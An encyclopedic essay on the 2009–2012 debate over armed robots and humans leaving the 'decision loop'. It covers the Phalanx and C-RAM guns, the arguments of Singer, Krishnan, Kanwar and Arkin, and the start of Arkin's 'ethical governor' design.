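# Robot warfare as humans leaving the decision loop: books, scholars and campaigners, 2009–2012

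## What "the loop" meant, and which armed robots existed in 2009

Robot warfare is the use in combat of uncrewed machines that sense their surroundings, move and sometimes fire under the control of a distant person, a computer program or both. Between 2009 and 2012, a few writers and a small group of academics, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), argued about how these machines were changing the human role in killing. In their books, Peter W. Singer and Armin Krishnan described people as leaving the decision to kill. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought a machine might one day make that decision more lawfully than a frightened soldier. ICRAC's founders wanted people to keep making it. Almost everyone in the debate asked whether a human was still "in the loop", an expression with two quite different origins.

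### The feedback circuit and the fighter pilot

In control engineering a loop is a circuit of measurement and correction. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. In many machines a person does the comparing and correcting, and engineers then treat the person as one more component. Bekey (1969), in *The Human Operator in Control Systems*, gives the steering of a car as an example, and traces this line of research to tank turrets and anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. Let i(t) be the direction of an enemy aircraft at time t, and r(t) the direction in which the gun points. The gunner sees the error,

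e(t) = i(t) − r(t),

on a display and turns a handwheel to bring it as near to zero as possible. The aircraft moves, the error comes back, and the gunner corrects again.

Bekey compared how well people and machines could fill that place in the circuit. Machines responded faster and kept up their performance for longer, but people coped better with events that no designer had foreseen and could generalise from a few cases, which machines of the 1960s could hardly do.

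The phrase appears in Pedelty (1965), *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NASA that divides control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without. According to Pedelty, engineers removed the human by building a system that worked with a person in it, establishing what the person did to control it, and designing machinery to do the same. The machinery replaced the person if it was precise and reliable enough; otherwise, the person stayed but had less drudgery, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Engineers in this field treated removing the human as an ordinary, uncontroversial design goal.

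The other origin is the "OODA loop" of John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and strategist, who divided a combat decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. A pilot who meets an unknown aircraft observes it by eye and on radar. She orients herself by interpreting what she has seen to work out the aircraft's type, its speed and whether it is hostile. She decides whether to fire, turn or leave. She acts, the situation changes, and she observes again. According to Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Understanding "the Loop"*, Boyd's insight was that the advantage in a dogfight lay with the pilot who decided faster and more accurately and could disrupt the opponent's cycle.

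Boyd was using the term "OODA loop" by the mid-1970s but did not sketch the loop until the 1990s, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on Slightly East of New, a website about his ideas. The diagram in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* is more complicated than a four-step cycle. Feedback runs from decision and action back to observation, and a line of "implicit guidance and control" connects orientation directly to action, so a well-trained pilot may act without a separate decision.

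A gunner tracking an aircraft is always in the engineers' circuit, no matter who gave the order to shoot. Boyd's model adds a "decide" step, which lets a reader ask whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Marra and McNeil found the language of the drone debate too imprecise, and took the loop under discussion to be Boyd's. His model also gives a reason to leave people out, since the faster side wins and people are slow. In its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force valued them partly for their potential to speed up the OODA loop, and expected humans to be increasingly "on the loop" instead of in it.

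### One gun under three arrangements

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each use of force before the weapon fires. A human is on the loop when the weapon can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets and nobody can approve or stop the attack. Writers in 2009 often used only "in" and "out", and older texts use "man in the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) presented the three classes together, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) credits the typology to Human Rights Watch.

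The Phalanx, a 20-millimetre Gatling gun with its own radar, can illustrate all three. The US Navy first installed it on a ship in 1980 as a last defence against incoming missiles. The navy built it to respond faster than a human can, as Kunstmann (2025) notes in *Close-in Weapons Systems*. A navy training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, describes two main ways of running it.

In manual mode, the radar detects a missile, the computer tracks it and classifies it as a threat, and the panel shows a "recommend fire" signal. Only the operator can fire the gun, so the human is in the loop.

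In automatic mode the computer goes through the same steps and then fires, checks whether it has destroyed the target, and carries on if it has not. The human operator is "on the loop", with a manual override that can break off the engagement.

The training text describes no third mode, so the last case is hypothetical. The human would be out of the loop if a crew left the gun in automatic mode and disconnected the override, because the gun would then fire on whatever its program classed as a threat and nobody could stop it.

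The radar, computer and gun are the same in all three cases, but if the operator does nothing, the gun can fire in automatic mode and not in manual mode. An operator who can only stop the gun has a veto, which is less than making the decision. The veto may also be of little use in practice. The training text gives less than a minute between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it, and Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but supervised it too little to matter.

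None of these labels measures how clever a machine is. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that a toaster and a landmine both have the human out of the loop once somebody has set them going. The labels also depend on which tasks the loop includes. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues for dropping the phrase in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, but on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. Similarly, an officer who switches a Phalanx to automatic has made a decision, though an earlier and more general one than the decision to shoot at a particular object.

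### Weapons under remote control and weapons that act alone

A tele-operated weapon is an armed machine that a person steers and fires from a distance. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The words "drone" and "robot" covered both, which caused much confusion because the armed robots the public knew about in 2009 were tele-operated.

The Predator was the most familiar armed robot. Wilson Quarterly's *Robots at War* (2009), an excerpt from Singer's book *Wired for War*, describes it as a propeller-driven aircraft, 27 feet long, that could stay up for 24 hours. It flew from bases in the war zone, while its pilot and sensor operator controlled it by satellite from about 7,500 miles away, mostly in converted trailers in Nevada. Some Predators carried Hellfire missiles. The Reaper was larger and more heavily armed. A person made the final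 decision to fire either aircraft's weapons.

SWORDS was a small tracked ground robot that the company Foster-Miller developed from its bomb-disposal robot, the TALON. It could carry a rifle, a machine gun or a grenade launcher, and a soldier drove it and fired its weapon by remote control. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, 2011) reports that three of them had been in Iraq for over a year and were still there in April 2008. Soldiers also improvised armed robots. One unit tied Claymore anti-personnel mines to the MARCBOT, a $5,000 scouting robot that looked like a toy truck, and sent it into alleys where they suspected an ambush. According to Singer, the MARCBOT was the first ground robot to draw blood in Iraq.

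Singer (2009), in *In the Loop?*, an essay of 28 January 2009, reported more than 5,300 drones in the US inventory and roughly 12,000 robots on the ground. He wrote that American forces had a handful of drones and no ground robots when they went into Iraq in 2003.

The handful and the 5,300 are not directly comparable. According to the fuller account in the Wilson Quarterly, the handful were the drones used in the invasion, whereas the 5,300 were all those the US military owned. The 12,000 was the upper end of a projection for the end of 2008. Earlier counts of ground robots were 150 at the end of 2004 and 2,400 at the end of 2005, and the number more than doubled the following year. Growth was still steep, but a large part of this fleet was unarmed, including the PackBot, a 42-pound machine that looked for roadside bombs, and the Raven, a camera plane about three feet long that a soldier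 launched by hand. The inventory figures are therefore evidence of how fast robots were arriving in war, but give very little information about how many could shoot or who decided when they did.

The machines closest to autonomy were defensive guns, which attracted much less attention. In 2005 the army had put C-RAM (counter rocket, artillery and mortar), a land version of the Phalanx, into Iraq, and more than twenty were in service there and in Afghanistan by early 2009. Singer wrote that it shot down rockets and mortar rounds without human command. But according to a US Army publication cited by Human Rights Watch, an operator first certified the target. Human Rights Watch added that this would have to happen almost instantly.

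Whether such guns counted as autonomous weapons depended on the definition. Noel Sharkey, a British robotics professor and one of ICRAC's founders, called a robot automatic if it ran through a pre-programmed sequence or moved in a structured setting, like an arm that paints cars in a factory. An autonomous robot, in his definition, also followed a program but worked in open surroundings and adjusted its movements to what its sensors detected. Human Rights Watch quoted this distinction, classed the Phalanx and C-RAM as automatic, and held in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Marchant and colleagues, including Arkin, classified weapons differently, listing the Phalanx, the Patriot anti-aircraft missile and the CAPTOR sea mine, which releases a torpedo by itself, as systems that humans were responsible for but did not directly supervise.

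If an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action, the Phalanx in automatic mode already was one, though only for the narrow task of shooting at fast objects approaching a ship. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had defensive systems with this kind of mode by 2015. None of these sources reports that any robot in 2009 moved among people and chose which of them to kill.

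### The law, the people and the dates

Much of the argument concerned two rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. One is distinction, the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. Human Rights Watch stressed that a soldier may have to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, which requires understanding what the person intends.

Proportionality bans attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Whoever plans an attack must weigh the two beforehand, but the law has no common unit for comparing them.

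Singer, then at the Brookings Institution in Washington, based his writing about the new machines on accounts from the people who built, flew and faced them. Krishnan, a political scientist, wrote *Killer Robots*, which examined whether autonomous weapons could be legal and ethical. Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, was designing software meant to make an armed robot obey the laws of war. Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, brought the subject to newspaper readers. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, came to the subject from arms control. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, doubted that anyone could meaningfully punish a robot. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, asked who would be responsible for a robot's war crime, and found serious difficulties with blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine. Sharkey, Altmann, Asaro and Sparrow founded ICRAC,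 which has no connection with the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross.

- August 2007: Sharkey warned in the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, against robots that would decide for themselves whom to kill.
- January 2009: Singer's *Wired for War* appeared. Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* and Krishnan's *Killer Robots* came out the same year.
- September 2009: the four founders set up ICRAC at Sheffield and issued its Mission Statement.
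- September 2010: ICRAC held a workshop of experts in Berlin, where a majority of the participants, but not all, backed a joint statement.
- October 2010: a United Nations human-rights investigator urged governments to address the legal and moral implications of lethal robots.
- 19 November 2012: Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

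## Singer and Krishnan: humans are already leaving the loop

In the 2000s American officers and officials usually answered worries about armed robots by saying that a human would always be in the loop. In "Always in the Loop?", the sixth chapter of *Wired for War*, Singer argued that this promise was already partly untrue. He condensed the argument in his essay *In the Loop?* and in the Wilson Quarterly excerpt. His evidence is mostly what soldiers, engineers and defence journalists told him or wrote, along with some military studies.

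### The promise and the bombsight

Singer found that specialists asked about the human role either changed the subject or spoke in absolutes. Eliot Cohen, a military scholar who had served in the State Department, said that people would "always want humans in the loop". An Air Force captain wrote much the same in his service's professional journal. Noah Shachtman, who edited military reporting at *Wired*, told Singer that the constant repetition sounded like brainwashing, though he could see the reasons for it. It calmed the public, and armed forces whose main skill is shooting and blowing things up did not want to hand that skill to machines.

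None of this disproves the promise. Cohen's remark is about what people will want, so it could be true even if they don't get it. Singer therefore turned to history and argued that humans had started moving out of the loop long before robots reached the battlefield. His earliest example is the Norden bombsight of the Second World War.

Carl Norden, a Dutch engineer working in the United States, built a bombsight, an analog computer for aiming bombs from aircraft. Once the crew had sighted it on a target, it used the aircraft's height and speed and the bomb's predicted path to calculate when to release the bomb. According to Singer, people reacted too slowly to use this calculation well in an aircraft moving faster than 300 feet per second. At that speed, a bomb released half a second late would land about 150 feet past the target. The bombsight therefore released the bomb itself, and it could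 also take over the flight controls through the autopilot on the final run. Its makers advertised that it could put a bomb in a pickle barrel from 20,000 feet. In combat, it typically came within 100 to 1,000 feet of the target, which was still far better than anything before it.

Singer paired this with a description by Captain Doug Fries, a radar navigator who bombed Iraq from a B-52 in 1991. According to Fries, the aircraft's computer opened the doors and "dropped the weapons into the dark".

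In both cases a machine chose the moment of release, but neither case shows a machine choosing what to bomb. Somebody had to point the Norden at a target before it did anything, so it had taken over part of Boyd's "act" step and none of "decide". Other weapons in the book were similar. A person had to find and mark the target for the laser-guided bombs of the 1991 Gulf War, which is why a navy admiral called smart bombs merely "pretty obedient". The Tomahawk cruise missile flew itself, but only to a target that someone had chosen before launch, and it could not react if things changed. Guided weapons rose from 7 per cent of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 1991 to 70 per cent of the bombs and missiles in the 2003 air campaign. Singer's early history is therefore good evidence that machines were doing more of the work of delivering weapons, but weak evidence that people were losing the choice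 of target.

He had better evidence for that in air defence. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, relying on the Aegis computer system, shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 crews of Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Singer concluded that the humans in the loop had "only veto power" in these cases, and that they were unwilling to use it against a computer they thought quicker and better than themselves. If he was right, a weapon could formally satisfy the official promise even if the person at the console decided very little.

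### Four reasons to let the machine fire

Singer then explained why he expected the human role to keep shrinking. The underlying reason was a general wish for more capable robots. Robert Epstein, a psychologist and expert on artificial intelligence, saw a paradox in that wish, because the military would want a robot that could learn and react but not one that was too creative, and he doubted that anyone could limit a really capable robot. Singer also described four more specific pressures that each gave officers a reason to make an exception to the rule.

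One was the cost of people. Unmanned vehicles save on personnel only if each operator looks after several of them. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, a modernisation plan priced at $230 billion in the Wilson Quarterly excerpt, was to create brigades with 330 unmanned vehicles and 300 manned ones. Two soldiers at identical consoles would supervise ten ground robots, which would work fairly independently but still need human permission to fire. Singer doubted that this would work, since studies had found that operators did much worse with even two aircraft than with one, and a battle would be harder than a test. He expected the army to respond by giving the robots more autonomy.

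Steering and watching the robots overload the operators as much as shooting does. A robot can find its own way down a road and still wait for permission to fire, as the army planned. Suppose the two soldiers need thirty seconds to judge each request. Together they can judge four a minute, so they keep up as long as each of the ten robots sends a request less than once every two and a half minutes. They would manage on a quiet patrol but probably not in an ambush. The army could also employ more operators and give up some of the savings. So a shortage of operators creates pressure for robots that drive themselves and, only in heavy fighting, for robots that fire by themselves.

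The radio link was another weakness. If a robot fires only when a distant operator authorises it, an enemy can disarm it by disrupting the connection. Singer described officers who disliked the idea of taking humans out of the loop but wanted a backup plan for a robot that had lost contact and was "fighting blind". Many ground robots in the 1980s had a similar weakness because developers steered them through long fibre-optic cables, which were easy to cut.

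A robot that loses contact can, however, go home or hold its fire instead of deciding for itself whom to shoot, which keeps the human in the loop. Krishnan mentions that the military robots of the time had this much simpler provision, a "return home" function for when communication failed. The drawback is that jamming then takes the robot out of the fight, and how much that matters depends on the enemy. An army facing insurgents who have no jamming equipment can easily accept this, while one facing a well-equipped state might lose the use of most of its robots on the first day.

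The third pressure Singer described was time. The C-RAM guns in Iraq and Afghanistan shot down about 70 per cent of the rockets and mortar rounds they engaged, which a person aiming by hand could not have done. Several robot makers had also added "counter-sniper" equipment, which automatically tracked anyone who fired at the robot and pointed a laser at them. A human then decided whether to shoot, and in those seconds the sniper might escape. An American officer pointed out that it was technically possible to replace the laser with a gun. An army colonel expected robots to end up fighting other robots in a loop so short that "there won't be any time in it for humans".

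Human delay has different consequences in these examples. If a person takes too long over an incoming mortar round, it lands and may kill someone, whereas a sniper may escape, which is a real military loss but leaves time for a decision. The targets also differ. A C-RAM gun targets small objects on a ballistic path, although Singer tells of one that locked on to a helicopter as if it were an oddly shaped rocket, after which engineers had to reconfigure the system to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft. A counter-sniper gun would fire at a person, perhaps in a room with other people in it. The colonel's remark about robots fighting robots is a forecast of a kind of war that nobody was fighting in 2009.

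The last pressure came from people's feelings about self-defence. As Shachtman put it, they felt "a little bit differently about the counterpunch than the punch". Gordon Johnson of the US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that worked on future ways of fighting, found automatic return fire attractive because a man who shot at American troops would probably be dead before he could drop his weapon and run. Johnson thought it would also discourage attackers, who would be risking their lives to destroy machines. Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported that most people in the debate accepted autonomous weapons more readily for self-defence, so Singer seems to have described the attitude correctly. But someone who accepts automatic return fire because the other side shot first does not yet have a reason to accept a robot that shoots first.

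### From exceptions to a slippery slope

Up to this point Singer was mainly reporting what he had read or heard about the promises, the bombsights, the army's plans and the officers' opinions. He began to predict when he wrote that each exception pushes people further from the absolute rule and down a "slippery slope".

The slippery slope does not follow logically, because a rule with four exceptions still applies wherever none of them does. A Predator crew watching a house for several hours over a working satellite link has only one aircraft to look after, is in contact with it, has plenty of time, and is not under fire. None of the four reasons for an exception applies, and the Predator was the kind of armed robot Americans knew best in 2009.

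Singer's claim is more plausible as an account of how institutions change. He quoted John Tirpak, an editor at *Air Force Magazine*, who expected that once robots had "a track record of reliability" in finding the right targets, "machines will be trusted". David Bruemmer, a scientist at the Idaho National Laboratory who studied how people and robots work together, had found that novices often got the most out of a robot because they trusted it and let it do its job. According to the Wilson Quarterly excerpt, Bruemmer predicted that designers would build in "dynamic autonomy", with soldiers giving a robot more or less freedom depending on their experience with it. In that case, humans would leave the loop gradually, unit by unit, as soldiers got used to the equipment, and no government would ever have to announce the change.

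This mechanism depends on people trusting a machine with one job because it succeeded at another, and often they should not. Shooting down a thousand mortar rounds is no evidence that a gun can distinguish a fighter from a farmer. A bad record can also reduce trust. The helicopter incident led engineers to restrict what C-RAM would shoot at, which is the opposite of the trend Singer describes.

In *Asleep at the Switch?*, Kerr and Szilagyi later described a mechanism that does not depend on a good record. They argue that a technology that changes what is possible also widens what people can regard as militarily "necessary". Waiting for a soldier to decide whether to return fire is normal practice until a gun exists that can do it instantly. After that, the same wait can look like a needless risk to the soldier's life. Each exception would then change the standard for judging the next. They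 nevertheless reject the view that armies are bound to adopt such weapons, and say the question is still open.

The history up to 2009 only modestly supports Singer. The Phalanx had been at sea for twenty-five years before the army brought it ashore as C-RAM to shoot at rockets and mortar rounds. That was a slow step in the direction he described, and the gun was still meant to shoot projectiles, not people.

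His better evidence is a series of documents showing that parts of the US military were studying what their leaders ruled out. Singer listed army research from 2004 which found that armed ground robots with a "quickdraw" response were much more effective than unarmed ones that had to call for fire from elsewhere. In 2007 the army asked companies to propose a system capable of fully autonomous engagement, and in 2008 the navy circulated research on how to operate armed autonomous systems in battle. A Joint Forces Command report was subtitled *Taking the Human Out of the Loop*. These papers make it hard to believe that "always" was settled policy. But armed forces study many weapons that they never buy, and a request for proposals doesn't mean that a robot will be built or allowed to shoot.

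In 2006 a Pentagon body called the Defense Safety Working Group considered letting armed autonomous systems destroy hostile weapons but not suspected combatants. Singer treated this as one more exception. It could equally serve as a limit, since the distinction between things and people does not depend on how fast or reliable the robot is. The limit would be hard to maintain in practice. Singer remarked that the robots could shoot at tanks and jeeps, "just not the people in them", but a shell that destroys a jeep is likely to kill the driver.

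Some of the engineers Singer interviewed expected an arrangement that "in the loop" and "out of the loop" do not describe well. Bart Everett, who pioneered robotics in the US Navy, imagined teams in which a robot worked with a soldier much as a police dog works with its handler. He did not foresee robots replacing troops wholesale any time soon. Another military project planned to give robots a "playbook", so that a soldier could call a play like a quarterback and the robots could adjust if the situation changed. The soldier in such a team decides what it will try to do, but whether he is still in the loop depends on whether the play leaves the shooting to the robots.

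### Thomas Adams and weapons too fast for people

Singer took his boldest prediction from Thomas Adams, a retired army colonel, whose article *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001) appeared in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. Adams started with "human space", Robert J. Bunker's term for the part of a battle that people can perceive with their own senses. For most of history, war had consisted of people running, dodging and throwing things at each other, and gunpowder let them throw things harder. Radar began to change this by letting crews fire at an enemy they saw only as a green shape on a screen. Cruise missiles then took over missions that had needed a pilot, and the Phalanx could carry out a whole engagement by itself. Adams thought future weapons would be "too fast, too small, too numerous", and would make the battlefield too complex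 for humans to direct.

Singer quoted Adams's description of the human in the loop as "a supervisor who serves in a fail-safe capacity", and presented it as a role that people were already coming to occupy. He also quoted Adams's forecast about speed and numbers, and his conclusion that the new technologies were taking people somewhere they might not want to go but were probably "unable to avoid". Singer did not mention in the essay that the forecast was eight years old. Adams made it before the invasion of Iraq and before the army had any of the ground robots described throughout Singer's book, so it was not based on experience with them.

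Adams and Singer also give different causes. Singer's slope is a series of choices, and officers can in principle refuse to make the next exception. Adams describes a limit of human perception. If a battle moves faster than anyone can follow, a commander who insists on approving every shot will lose to one who does not, even if both would like to keep people in charge. Boyd's model leads to the same conclusion. But the argument applies only to fights at that speed between opponents who both have the weapons for them. It has little to do with the search for a few insurgents in a town, where a drone crew may watch for days. And since the danger to the slower side comes from what the other side has built, "unable to avoid" is right only if the two could never agree to hold back.

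In a passage quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Adams suggested that future generations might come to see tactical warfare as "properly the business of machines" and unsuitable for people. *Parameters* reprinted his article in 2011, during the debate over Singer's and Krishnan's books.

Singer wrote that autonomous armed robots were coming because they made too much sense "to the people that matter", and closed the essay with a special operations officer who was frightened by the prospect and thought it inevitable. He called for an open discussion of questions that his society "had better start facing", but did not propose a ban, a limit or any rule about who should decide. He was at least as interested in another danger, that war without casualties would be easier to start. Lawrence Korb, a former assistant secretary of defense, told him that he supported unmanned systems because they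 saved lives, but feared that they would persuade leaders and voters that war required little sacrifice.

### Krishnan's two departures

Armin Krishnan did look for a point at which automation should stop. The publisher's summary of *Killer Robots* (Krishnan 2009) describes two stages, in which humans first leave the battlefield and may one day also be largely excluded from the decision cycle. The book opens with an example of the first stage, a November 2002 attack in Yemen in which a remote pilot flying a CIA Predator fired a missile at a moving car and killed all four people in it. Krishnan saw in the attack a glimpse of soldiers disappearing from the battlefield altogether and, "at least potentially", of humans disappearing from the decision.

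Krishnan defined a robot as a machine that can sense its environment, follows a program, and can manipulate or interact with its surroundings. A device that only obeys a remote control is not a robot by this definition, because a robot needs at least some autonomy. The operator of a tele-operated machine does the perceiving and thinking, while an autonomous machine directs itself. Krishnan treated the difference as one of degree. A tele-operated aircraft that can fly home alone after losing its radio link already has a little autonomy, and he expected later robots to choose their own routes and work out how best to reach an objective.

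Krishnan's concept of autonomy is therefore broader than the ability to select and attack targets without further human action. He used "robot" loosely for any programmed or autonomous weapon, including the cruise missile, which he called a robot plane that is not expected to come back. He reported that more than 40 countries were developing robotic weapons and that about 75 were believed to have cruise missiles or anti-ship missiles. These figures show how widely programmed weapons had spread, not how many countries had weapons that selected their own targets. His estimate of the American robot fleet was more cautious than Singer's, at a little over 6,000 ground vehicles compared with roughly 12,000.

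Krishnan also put a different cause first than Singer did. According to a chapter-by-chapter review of *Killer Robots* in the *Central European Journal of International and Security Studies*, he began with modern societies' growing unwillingness to accept the deaths of their soldiers, which led armed forces to look for ways to fight with fewer people. Autonomous weapons also draw no salary, feel no pain or fear, and can be more precise than a soldier, so Krishnan expected large-scale use to lower defence budgets substantially.

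American politics offers some support for this. In 2000 Senator John Warner, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, pushed through targets requiring a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. According to Singer, Warner believed the public would never again tolerate losses like those of Korea or Vietnam, and he hoped high technology would attract recruits. Singer says that what robots could do at the time played no part in the demand.

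Fear of casualties explains why soldiers leave the battlefield, but not why they would then give up the decision. A Predator's crew is already safe in Nevada, and handing its decisions to a computer would not make it any safer. Singer's four pressures explain this second step. Moving the crew thousands of miles away does not by itself take them out of the loop, but it makes them easier to cut off, because every order then has to travel over a link that an enemy can attack. Once commanders want more robots than they have operators, each operator also has less attention for any one robot.

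Krishnan was confident about the technology. He pointed to the races for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 none of the 15 vehicles got further than eight miles along a 142-mile course. A year later five vehicles finished, and in 2007 eleven finalists drove among human-driven cars in an urban setting with only one crash. He took this as proof of rapid progress, though he admitted that driving over rough ground under fire while engaging suitable targets was much harder than obeying traffic rules. Krishnan concluded that autonomous killer robots did not yet exist, but that there were "no technical reasons" why they could not arrive fairly soon, in historical terms. However, the races tested driving and did not show that a vehicle could tell soldiers from civilians, as the rule of distinction requires.

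Krishnan's main legal and ethical finding was that the greatest obstacles to automated weapons would probably be legal and ethical, since engineers would no doubt overcome the technical ones. He also described a dispute inside the US Army between traditionalists and revolutionaries, with many commanders reluctant to let a machine decide and act on its own. According to the journal's review of *Killer Robots*, he expected the voice of society to overcome the traditionalists. That expectation is in tension with his main finding, because the public that wants fewer dead soldiers is also the public most likely to have moral objections to robots that kill. Krishnan relied on the same public to explain both why the weapons would come and what might hold them back.

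Some of the dangers Krishnan discussed went well beyond the laws of war, including robots taking jobs, the possible rights of robots, wars fought with microscopic machines, and swarms of weapons that turn against their creators. He thought political leaders would probably fail to grasp the power of autonomous weapons, as he believed they had with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. He wanted states to bring the weapons within international law and supervise the technology's development. He did not want to abolish them entirely, because limited use might make war more effective and less deadly, and under some conditions might even help bring peace.

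Krishnan, who signed ICRAC's Berlin Statement in 2010, later specified the limits he wanted. E-IR's *Author profile* of him summarises a May 2013 article in which he recommended international limits on autonomous weapons outside war zones, for example in policing and domestic counterterrorism, and especially in offensive roles. This turns the preference for using such weapons only in response to an attack, which Singer had seen as a step towards removing humans from the loop, into a legal boundary. It would let ships keep their Phalanx guns but forbid robots from hunting people. Cases in between would be difficult to police, because somebody could mount a sentry gun that defends a base on a vehicle and use it to attack a nearby village.

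The journal's reviewer thought Krishnan's own uncertainty was the core of the book. Krishnan admired the future robots' effectiveness but warned that they could destroy life on Earth. The two views are compatible if the danger comes from unlimited use, which is a reason to prefer regulation to either unrestricted use or a complete ban. In 2009 this position still lacked a way to tell limited use from unlimited use, and Krishnan's broad definition of "autonomous" could not provide one.

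### Vik Kanwar and the removal of humans

Lawyers and human-rights scholars soon took up these books. Zwanenburg (2010), in *Marten Zwanenburg on Killer Robots*, reviewed Krishnan's book for *Human Rights & Human Welfare*, a journal at the University of Denver. Vik Kanwar of Jindal Global Law School in India, who had advised the arms-trade campaign Control Arms, made the fullest attempt to read the new books together. *Kanwar* (2010), a June 2010 post on the blog ilreports, carried the abstract of his review essay, and the *Harvard National Security Journal* published the essay a year later.

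In *Post-Human Humanitarian Law* (2011), Kanwar reviewed Singer and Krishnan alongside Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* and William Boothby's *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict*. He was interested in the tension between autonomy and accountability. The more a weapon does by itself, the harder it is to find a person who should answer for what it did. Kanwar argued that the concern for international humanitarian law was "the gradual removal of humans", not the introduction of robots.

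Lawyers could control the arrival of robots by examining each new machine and deciding whether to allow it, but that review could miss a gradual removal of humans. An army might add automatic return fire to a robot that lawyers had already approved, then a fallback mode for lost contact, then a second robot for the same operator. Each change might look reasonable, and no single one would mark the moment when people stopped deciding. This is Singer's sequence of exceptions as a lawyer would see it. Even if his slope is not inevitable, somebody would need to keep track of how much the humans are still doing.

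International lawyers use "humanization" to describe the growing concern in the laws of war with protecting individual people as well as the interests of states. That concern had focused mainly on victims. Kanwar thought that autonomous weapons also raised "post-human" concerns, because the law had always been able to assume that the attacking side included a human being who could understand a rule, obey or break it, and stand trial.

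Whether removing that person is a loss depends on what he contributed. Kevin Jon Heller, writing later in the same journal, observed that almost every critique of autonomous weapons rests on the fact that they are not human. He challenged the claim that only someone capable of suffering and sacrifice may decide to kill, and the claim that a machine without compassion could never comply with the law. Soldiers also murder prisoners, panic and take revenge. In one of the four books Kanwar reviewed, Arkin gave that record as his reason for trying to build a robot that would behave better.

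## Arkin: a machine might make the decision more lawfully than a soldier

Ronald Arkin thought an armed robot only had to behave better than the people already fighting, and he did not claim it would be a perfect soldier. His *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) put forward the hypothesis he had described to the *New York Times* the year before, that intelligent robots "can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He did not think this would take human-level intelligence. In a *New Scientist* report of February 2008, which CounterVortex reprinted as *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"*, he said that battlefield robots would be "more like dogs", useful in specialised situations.

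### Why a robot might do better

Arkin's best argument is that a robot does not need to protect itself. Suppose a car drives too fast towards a checkpoint. A soldier has to decide whether to shoot before he knows who is in it, because if it contains a bomb and he waits, he will die. A robot could wait, and its commander would risk only a machine. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argued that a robot should value civilian lives above its own survival, so that nobody could excuse a civilian's death as the robot's self-defence. But they allowed a robot to defend human soldiers, so if soldiers are standing beside it at the checkpoint, it has no more time to decide than they do.

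The book gives other reasons, which Marchant and colleagues reproduce. Engineers could give robots a wider range of sensors than people have. Robots would have no fear or anger. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which Arkin believed had contributed to the Vincennes disaster, and designers could avoid this habit in robots. Robots could combine reports from many distant sensors faster than a person could. They could also watch the soldiers they worked with and report any crimes, and Arkin thought a robot's presence alone might make soldiers behave better.

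Several of these advantages don't depend on the robot making the decision. A Predator's crew is also out of danger, so it can wait, and it can use better sensors too. A camera on a tele-operated robot can record a crime as well as one on an autonomous robot. Only the absence of emotion and the speed of handling information are reasons to take the decision away from people. Operators can still do wrong from a distance, and Arkin, Ulam and Wagner pointed in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* to documented abuses of Predators and Reapers with a human directly in charge.

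Arkin also believed that autonomous weapons were coming whatever he did. He and his colleagues called the weapons' arrival on the battlefield "a simple matter of time", and he felt a moral responsibility to reduce the danger to civilians when it happened. *No Evil Robots*, a web page addressed to robotics researchers, argued that scientists and engineers could still choose whether to build them. Arkin's legally restrained robots have to compare well with unrestrained ones if autonomous weapons are inevitable, and with tele-operated weapons too if they are not.

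### The four parts of the software

According to *Communications of the ACM*, the US Army Research Office gave Arkin a three-year, $300,000 grant in 2006 to survey opinion, design a system and test a prototype. *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of course slides by Briggs (2010), lists the four parts of the design as an ethical governor, ethical behavioural control, an ethical adaptor and a responsibility advisor.

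The governor is a program between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin took the name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe speeds. Before the robot fires, the governor checks the proposed shot against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may or must shoot on a particular mission. Its test amounts to

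fire = D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P,

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". D is true if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is a prohibition and is true if the shot would break it, so a single true F blocks the shot. Each O is an obligation in the mission's orders, such as an order to attack enemy convoys, and at least one must apply. P is true if the program can find a proportionate way to attack.

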